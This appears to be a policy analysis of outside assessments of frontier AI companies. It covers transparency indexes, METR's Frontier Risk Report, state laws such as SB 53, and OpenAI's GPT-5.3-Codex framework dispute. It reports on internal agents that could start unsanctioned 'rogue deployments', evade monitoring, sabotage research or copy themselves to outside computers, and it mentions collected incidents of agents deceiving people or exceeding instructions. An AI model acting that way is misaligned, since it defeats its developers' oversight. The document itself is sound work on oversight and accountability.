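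OpenAI shows the reverse pattern. It earned only one of the 34 points for what goes into a model, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. On risks and safeguards it earned seven points out of ten, as many as Anthropic. The total score on the Transparency Index is therefore a poor guide to safety reporting, which is better judged from the ten questions on risks and safeguards alone.

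The similarity between the rankings is weak evidence that either is right. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents, so a company that publishes little tends to get low grades for practice as well. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company could fail despite having excellent private safeguards, or do well by exaggerating its safeguards.

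### Objections to the scores

Critics of the AI Safety Index can fairly object to the reviewers' discretion. Without fixed weights, two reviewers might give the same grade for different reasons, or different grades because they care about different things. The institute replies that fixed weights would prevent experts from emphasising what they consider critical, and that it gave them absolute standards to grade against. That is a good reason for discretion, but the institute also keeps individual grades confidential, which this reply doesn't justify. Readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer thought a company mediocre or that the panel was split between B and D. The institute could publish anonymous grades with little downside.

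The Transparency Index does better here because it gives a reason for every score, so anyone can dispute a particular point. This matters because the Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which ranked first. The researchers disclose these partnerships and state that they did not affect the results, a claim readers can check against IBM's answers.

The Future of Life Institute, which aims to reduce large-scale risks from AI, chose both the indicators and the reviewers for the AI Safety Index. Some reviewers are campaigners as well as experts. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation. On the institute's web page for the index, reviewer David Krueger calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute responds that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it published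 the evidence they used.

The institute's advocacy is most visible in the information-sharing domain. Opposing a ban on superintelligence is a policy position rather than a failure to share information, and a company that ignores the institute's survey may have published the same facts elsewhere. But these scoring choices hardly affect the ranking. Without this domain in the averages, the order would stay the same, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose overall scores differ by 0.01. The institute's views probably affect the harshness of the grades more than the order of the companies. A panel less worried about superintelligence might have given Anthropic a B, but it would have had to disagree strongly about the evidence to rank Mistral above Anthropic.

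The indexes may also give companies credit for paperwork. IBM formatted nearly all its answers to the Transparency Index like the researchers' examples. This made them easy to compare, but it also shows how a company with enough staff can prepare for the test. In the AI Safety Index, xAI's best grade was a D, which it got for both its safety framework and information sharing. Yet the institute found that no procedure linked xAI's risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. The reviewers marked xAI down for this gap, which a count of documents would not have revealed.

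The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no safety frameworks, and they do some of their safety work in response to Chinese regulation. The institute therefore gave reviewers an explanation of the Chinese rules. Even so, a company that reports to its government but not to the public will look worse to foreign reviewers than an equally careful one that publishes a long policy.

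### Whether ranking changes conduct

Ranking has clearly led to some disclosures. The new information in 2024 became public because the researchers asked companies for it, and some companies set up internal processes for answering. Security against model theft is another example. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, in some cases because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

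The companies that improved most had commercial reasons to do so. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon sell their models mainly to other businesses, and they averaged 68 points. Companies that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Few consumers choose a chatbot by its maker's transparency score, but a bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and will want to know about its training data and safeguards. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy, and a good score helps it win such customers.

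For the largest developers the effect seems weak. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the Transparency Index. The Transparency Index attributes this to the companies wanting to avoid an embarrassing rank but gaining little from a high one. Meta's record is hard to reconcile with even this modest effect. Among the companies scored every year, Meta ranked first in 2023. By 2025 its score had fallen by almost half, and it seems to have suffered little for it.

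The AI Safety Index shows some signs of improvement. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, and the institute listed Google DeepMind's addition of manipulation to its framework as progress. But new laws and rules explain these changes at least as well. The institute notes that five companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Wan and colleagues had already pointed out that Google's new section on harmful manipulation matched a risk named in the EU Code of Practice.

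xAI allows the clearest comparison between the two kinds of pressure. It had answered the institute's previous survey, but in 2026 it did not reply and fell from fourth place to seventh. It did keep publishing a safety framework. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated the day before California's disclosure law took effect, the company declares that it complies with that law. One company is thin evidence, and xAI had other reasons to write a framework, including its partial signature of the EU Code. Still, it ignored a questionnaire that it was free to ignore and produced the document that the state required.

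Rankings may influence lawmakers more than they influence the companies being ranked. According to Wan and colleagues, the first Transparency Index contributed to the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. Disclosure of training data will be a test of whether legal requirements work better than rankings. Companies have disclosed little about their training data in all three editions, and in 2025 eight of the 13 earned no points for describing it. The AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on. The researchers aligned their questions with the EU's template for that summary, and they expect the law to raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards.

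## Outside assessors with private access: METR's Frontier Risk Report

The Future of Life Institute graded companies mainly on public documents, so it often couldn't tell careless companies from secretive ones. An assessor who can study a company's models and internal records has a better chance of telling them apart. In early 2026 the nonprofit METR tried this kind of assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once, and in May it published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

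### How the pilot worked

METR assessed whether the AI agents these companies used internally might act against their developers' wishes. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

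According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR added its own evidence from six benchmarks, four of which it had developed, and eight open-ended challenges. It also collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. Some of these came from published system cards, and the companies reported others to METR privately.

METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. After that, METR wrote the public report on all four companies. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

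METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it highly robust.

### Assessing a company rather than a model

Outside assessors usually test one model shortly before its release. METR argued in January 2025 that this was inadequate, because models can be dangerous before the public can use them. An agent with access to its developer's code and computers could do harm there even if no customer ever used it.

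Much of the evidence also concerns the company more than any one model. The chance that staff would notice a misbehaving agent depends on what they let it do and how they supervise it, and the same arrangements may apply to several models. A tester who receives only a model sees none of this. METR told its donors that the breadth of its evidence had let it set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The point is sound, because setting a bound on what agents could do inside a company requires knowledge of the company, although METR had a reason to praise its own work to donors.

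This kind of assessment, however, becomes outdated quickly. METR published its findings two months after the assessment period ended, and it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so readers in May were already relying on an old measurement. Testing at release at least ensures that someone looks at each new model the public can use. METR has also continued to test models at release, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

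### What the companies could still control

METR designed the pilot to win the companies' cooperation. It acknowledged in a footnote that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and openly explained why.

Any company could withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR had already written its private report by then, so a company could read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay. Readers can't tell whether a developer missing from the public report, such as xAI, was never invited, refused, or withdrew after an unfavorable assessment. The report is therefore stronger evidence about the four companies it covers than about the whole industry, which may well be worse. Still, those four include the developers of the strongest public models, so the option to withdraw unannounced weakened the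 report less than it might have.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It stated that, apart from the cases it noted, nothing important to those conclusions was missing. That should reassure a reader who trusts METR and cares about the overall finding, but it is less helpful for other questions, such as how well a particular company supervises its agents. METR admitted that the companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note, so a reader with such a question wouldn't know where the gaps were.

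The effect of METR's relations with the companies is the hardest to allow for. METR needs companies to invite it back, and it acknowledged that this influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These omissions probably favour the companies, because although a careful researcher might drop any weak and marginal claim, METR described doing so for unflattering ones. A lack of criticism therefore doesn't amount to praise. The main conclusion was not flattering, which suggests that the pressure affected the details more than the overall judgement.

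### Terms before and after the pilot

METR's earlier work with Anthropic was narrower than the Frontier Risk Report, for which METR chose the question and drew its own conclusion. In the earlier reviews, METR checked an argument Anthropic had made on a question Anthropic had chosen. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the draft both with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and described the redactions to readers.

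In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating research. It published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report as the update anticipated. Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as an internal staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

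Anthropic loosened its terms in October 2026, after promising stronger outside assessment and signing a White House accord that calls for external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR staff moved into the company's offices, and Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they use company equipment and internal tools, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

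Before this announcement, METR had agreed to a review on the old terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. After its comments, the reviewers changed some wording and improved a method but kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto should lower a reader's confidence somewhat, because blocked reviews never appear and the published ones may be the favourable ones.

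METR's deepest look inside a company so far is an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August to October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

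Readers can see little of the evidence behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since evidence about why research is going faster could easily reveal how to speed it up. METR had secured the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust. They would have known less under the pilot's rules, which let METR decide which redactions to mention.

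METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more harmful, because a second opinion would help most where the evidence is ambiguous. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had published *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) six weeks earlier. She argued that outsiders should have to trust assessors not to lie but, as far as possible, should not have to rely on their scientific judgement. If assessors publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and companies can hire the friendly assessors. Cotra accepted that some redaction is unavoidable, but by her standard METR's November assessment fell well short on the most important evidence.

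Companies also have to trust an assessor to keep their secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's infrastructure in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company could reasonably consider such incidents when deciding how much to share.

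### How independent METR is

AP (2026) described METR as an "independent monitoring group" when it reported the November findings. The description is fair as far as money goes. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free computing from the companies, provided as tokens for running their models, but it could probably manage without them. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

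Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is nevertheless too close to Anthropic and too small to check it, and that it has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Some of the evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

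Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave. It is less clear that the social ties make METR lenient, because METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A captured reviewer would have had little reason to write that. Still, readers see only the disagreements that are published. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition, but it can't do this work without access from the company.

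Other critics suspect the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. Those sympathies might lead an assessor to exaggerate risks, just as friendships at the company might lead one to play them down. Publishing the evidence would help readers check for both biases.

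### Access for government institutes

Governments have their own assessors. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, and published a joint report on the results. They had no legal power to demand access to the model, but the American institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that year for access to major new models before and after release.

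A government institute has some advantages over a nonprofit. It can draw on classified knowledge, which matters most for weapons, and it can take a worrying result straight to officials who might act on it. But these tests were tied to the release of particular models, so the public learned little from them about what a company was doing internally between releases. The terms of the testing can also be unclear. For example, readers of OpenAI's system card for o3 couldn't tell who controlled publication. Readers of METR's report know much more about what the companies could remove from it.

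METR also has ties to the government assessors. The British institute is one of METR's funders and partners, and METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control. If METR and the British institute reached the same conclusion about a model, their agreement would be slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected assessors.

### The second round

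METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. As of 5 December, it had not announced a second round on its website, but this is only weak evidence that none has begun, because the site's lists of recent work omit even the first report. If METR again lets companies withdraw without public notice, it also has good reason not to name the participants until it publishes. Any of the four companies in the first round could decline to join a second.

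## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, document each new frontier model when they release it, and send the state some information in confidence. California does not examine the companies' models or records, as METR does when a developer allows it. Earlier versions of the bill would have required independent audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

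### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener first tried to regulate frontier developers with SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that bill would have required developers to have safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down completely, report incidents within 72 hours, and hire an independent auditor every year. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, or 30% for repeat violations. Critics thought the shutdown rule was technically infeasible and would hold back open-source development, since a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

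Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked for an approach based more firmly on evidence. He convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended the principle "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them because companies hold most of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify their claims.

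Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to follow this principle, adding reporting duties to a bill that already protected whistleblowers and provided for a public computing cluster. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presents these duties as turning voluntary promises, including the Seoul commitments, into law and creating a level playing field. The level playing field is a good argument for a mandate, because a company that publishes its risks voluntarily can lose business to one that publishes nothing.

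Lawmakers then narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025), they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and moved assessments of risk from internal use out of public disclosures and into confidential summaries for the state. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

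### Who has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the failed federal rule. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't avoid the law by starting from a smaller model and doing most of the training afterwards.

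Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it at release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue would face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring these duties.

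The computing threshold is hard for outsiders to apply because many companies keep secret how much computing power they use to train their models. It could also miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but only the legislature can change them.

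SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
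- evading the control of its developer or user.

Discrimination and leaks of personal information fall outside this definition. So does harm from the federal government's lawful activities.

### What the public sees

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including protection of unreleased models from theft, risks from internal use, and the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The third-party requirement is much weaker than SB 1047's audits, because a company has to describe its approach to outside assessment but the law sets no minimum amount of it.

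The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law does not forbid weakening a framework, so a company can drop an inconvenient promise and explain why up to a month later. Critics can then object to the change or the reasons given for it.

The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

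Under SB 53's deadline, releasing a covered model weeks before its model card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would now break the law. SB 53 exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but a company probably could not qualify just by calling a public release experimental. A count of computing operations now determines whether a model is a frontier model, whereas OpenAI used its own judgement for GPT-4.1.

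The law is much less demanding about content, requiring summaries but none of the details that the STREAM standard calls for. It encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A company could therefore publish far less than Google did about Gemini 4 Argon and still comply.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted material for five years. Readers should therefore usually know when something is missing, which wasn't always true of METR's pilot. But SB 53 does not require companies to give the state the unredacted versions, so officials would not routinely discover that a company had used "trade secrets" to hide an embarrassing result.

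SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban extends beyond the required documents, so it could plausibly apply to an interview or a blog post. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that deliberately hid a bad test result would have difficulty claiming this exemption. But the exemption would probably protect many of the weak arguments that critics found in the 2025 system cards, because a company can sincerely believe a conclusion that its tests don't support.

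### What only the state sees

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles the state's disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule". They can cover models that the company never releases.

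The company writes the summary, and the statute gives the office no express power to demand the assessment behind it. Only staff who need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. This secrecy might make companies franker about unreleased models. But it also prevents the public and rival experts from noticing when a summary is vague, and it is unclear whether the office has the expertise to notice.

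Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. This narrow category mostly covers events causing death or injury. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes the emergency office's portal, where companies submit both kinds of report and members of the public can report incidents. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks of doing so. The provision allowing this does not mention internal-use summaries.

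From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised, combined information and will omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because so few companies are large frontier developers, even a short description of an incident could identify one, so officials may have to keep the report vague. The report will also cover only incidents that meet the law's narrow definition. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover an OpenAI hacking incident that year. A first report with few or no incidents would therefore be poor evidence that little had gone wrong.

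The office does not have to mention internal-use summaries in this report, so the public might never learn how many companies submitted them, how often, or whether any worried officials.

### Whistleblowers

Employees could reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

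An employee who qualifies for protection and sues over retaliation can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The main criticism of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover few people. They apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Newsom's working group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, and Wiener's July version of the bill still covered contractors. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that broader protection might have let people use it unfairly against companies, and that companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. This worry is reasonable for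 disclosures to journalists but weaker here, because the law protects only reports to officials and people inside the company.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk, and a risk can exist before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press also argues that the law mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred, but the statute does not support this reading. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that definition only helps determine which employees are covered. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger and doesn't have to prove that a disaster would follow. The threshold for catastrophic risk is still high, since a danger to 20 people would not meet it.

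California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. It protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, and SB 53 explicitly preserves those rights. Because SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, an engineer outside the safety team who sees the company skip a promised test could report that as a violation. Contractors, and ordinary employees who notice a danger that breaks no rule, have the least protection. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) nevertheless credits SB 53 with giving employees a secure way to raise concerns and requiring companies to tell them their rights.

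### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a stricter law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the bill also included an audit requirement, which was removed after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that brought the law much closer to SB 53.

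Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act now require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law on this model, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. A developer can therefore use largely the same documents in all three states. The table shows the main differences.

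| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The fines are small in all three states. A company counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit by a state would be embarrassing, but a company that stood to gain much more from releasing a model early could afford to pay. The maximum fine under SB 1047 would have been tens of millions of dollars for a model that cost hundreds of millions to train.

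A shorter deadline for incident reports helps if officials can act on them, because a stolen model could do a lot of harm in 15 days. But early reports are often incomplete. Illinois addresses this by starting the reporting period only when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and by letting it amend the report later.

New York's more important change may be the creation of an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, with the power to write detailed rules. The office could clarify vague duties without a new law, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only on when federal incident reporting may replace state reporting. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the New York office and help pay its running costs, according to BillTrack50. This gives the office some funding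 for expert staff.

Illinois has gone furthest on verification. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

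These audits will check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, but not whether the framework is adequate, so a company that promises little could pass easily. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to stay on good terms with it. Companies may forbid auditors to take notes or copy documents, which protects secrets but makes a thorough audit harder.

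Even the state will normally see only the redacted audit report. The act requires the company to send that version to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, and it also allows redactions when those offices ask for access. The auditor might therefore know of a serious problem that officials can't read about in detail, though the report must state whether the company substantially complied.

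Illinois's whistleblower provisions closely follow California's, as do those in a recent Connecticut law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which LawAI describes as broader than California's in some respects.

Bailey (2026), in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, compares the three laws and argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. This argument is persuasive against rules that specify particular tests, which would soon be out of date, but less so against audits, because an auditor can check a company against the commitments in its current framework.

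### The first eleven months

It is fairly easy to check whether a company has the framework SB 53 requires and whether it published a system card on time, but much harder to tell whether it follows the framework. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking its own when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Almost nothing is public about the confidential summaries of internal use that the law also requires, so outsiders can't tell whether companies are complying with that requirement.

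California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 as of 5 December 2026. Only the attorney general can seek the law's fines, and only by suing, so a case would probably be public, though an investigation might not be. The lack of lawsuits could therefore reflect good compliance, undisclosed investigations, or violations that nobody has noticed.

What good compliance would look like is also unsettled. In their November 2026 report, Singer and colleagues write that California still has to make good decisions about how detailed a framework must be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. They call SB 53 a critical first step, and want the state to improve its ability to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

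Singer and colleagues are well informed but not detached. One of them, Cuéllar, co-led the working group whose principle the law follows, and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. They say SB 53 empowers government to verify companies' claims, which seems generous. The state can read what companies send it and sue them if it finds a violation, but SB 53 gives officials no express right to inspect or test a model themselves.

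In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that the three states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help an agency notice if a company describes the same risk differently in different states. It would also give attackers another system to target, and California might first have to clarify whether its officials may share internal-use summaries.

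The federal government could still disrupt these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI regulations in court. In July 2026 Wilson Sonsini reported no federal challenge to California's or New York's law, but thought Illinois's law was more exposed because of its audit requirement. All three states have tried to reduce conflict with the federal government by letting companies follow an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead of some state rules. In California and New York this option covers only incident reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), while Illinois extends it to frameworks and audits.

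California is moving back towards outside checks. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November 2026 his administration recommended mandatory independent oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 53 still does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

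## When a company's own framework binds it: the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 faced its first public test on 5 February 2026, five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its safety framework. Within days, a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that the framework requires at that level. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

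The disputed safeguards are meant to protect against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's staff use its coding models, and one that was good at hacking might be able to evade the company's monitoring, sabotage its research or copy itself to outside computers.

### The disputed wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table with separate columns for capability thresholds, the risks they create and the safeguards required. In the row for High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a full cyberattack without human direction, appears only in the risk column. There OpenAI explains that a hacking model with this ability could bypass OpenAI's monitoring and so undermine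 its tracking of every other risk.

OpenAI reads the condition in the risk column as applying to the safeguards column too. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework gives this reading some support. It calls the safeguards "guidelines", and OpenAI chooses them by first working out how harm could plausibly occur. If the harm requires autonomy, a model without autonomy has less need of the safeguard.

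But OpenAI's reading fits poorly with the rest of the framework. A second table covers abilities that OpenAI is still studying, including long-range autonomy. It lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a potential response when a model with that ability is also High in hacking, biology or self-improvement. If OpenAI's reading were right, the line in the cyber row would add little. The framework also includes OpenAI's argument, "Lack of autonomous capability", in its list of claims that the company can use to show that a model is safe from misalignment. This suggests that OpenAI should have made the argument in a safeguards report, not used it as a reason to skip one.

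*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's post from ten months before the dispute, called cyber "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". Nathan Calvin of Encode also found the text unambiguous. OpenAI may be sincere about what it meant, but The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. SB 53's good-faith exemption would not clearly help OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements, not the duty to follow the framework.

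### Whether the model lacked autonomy

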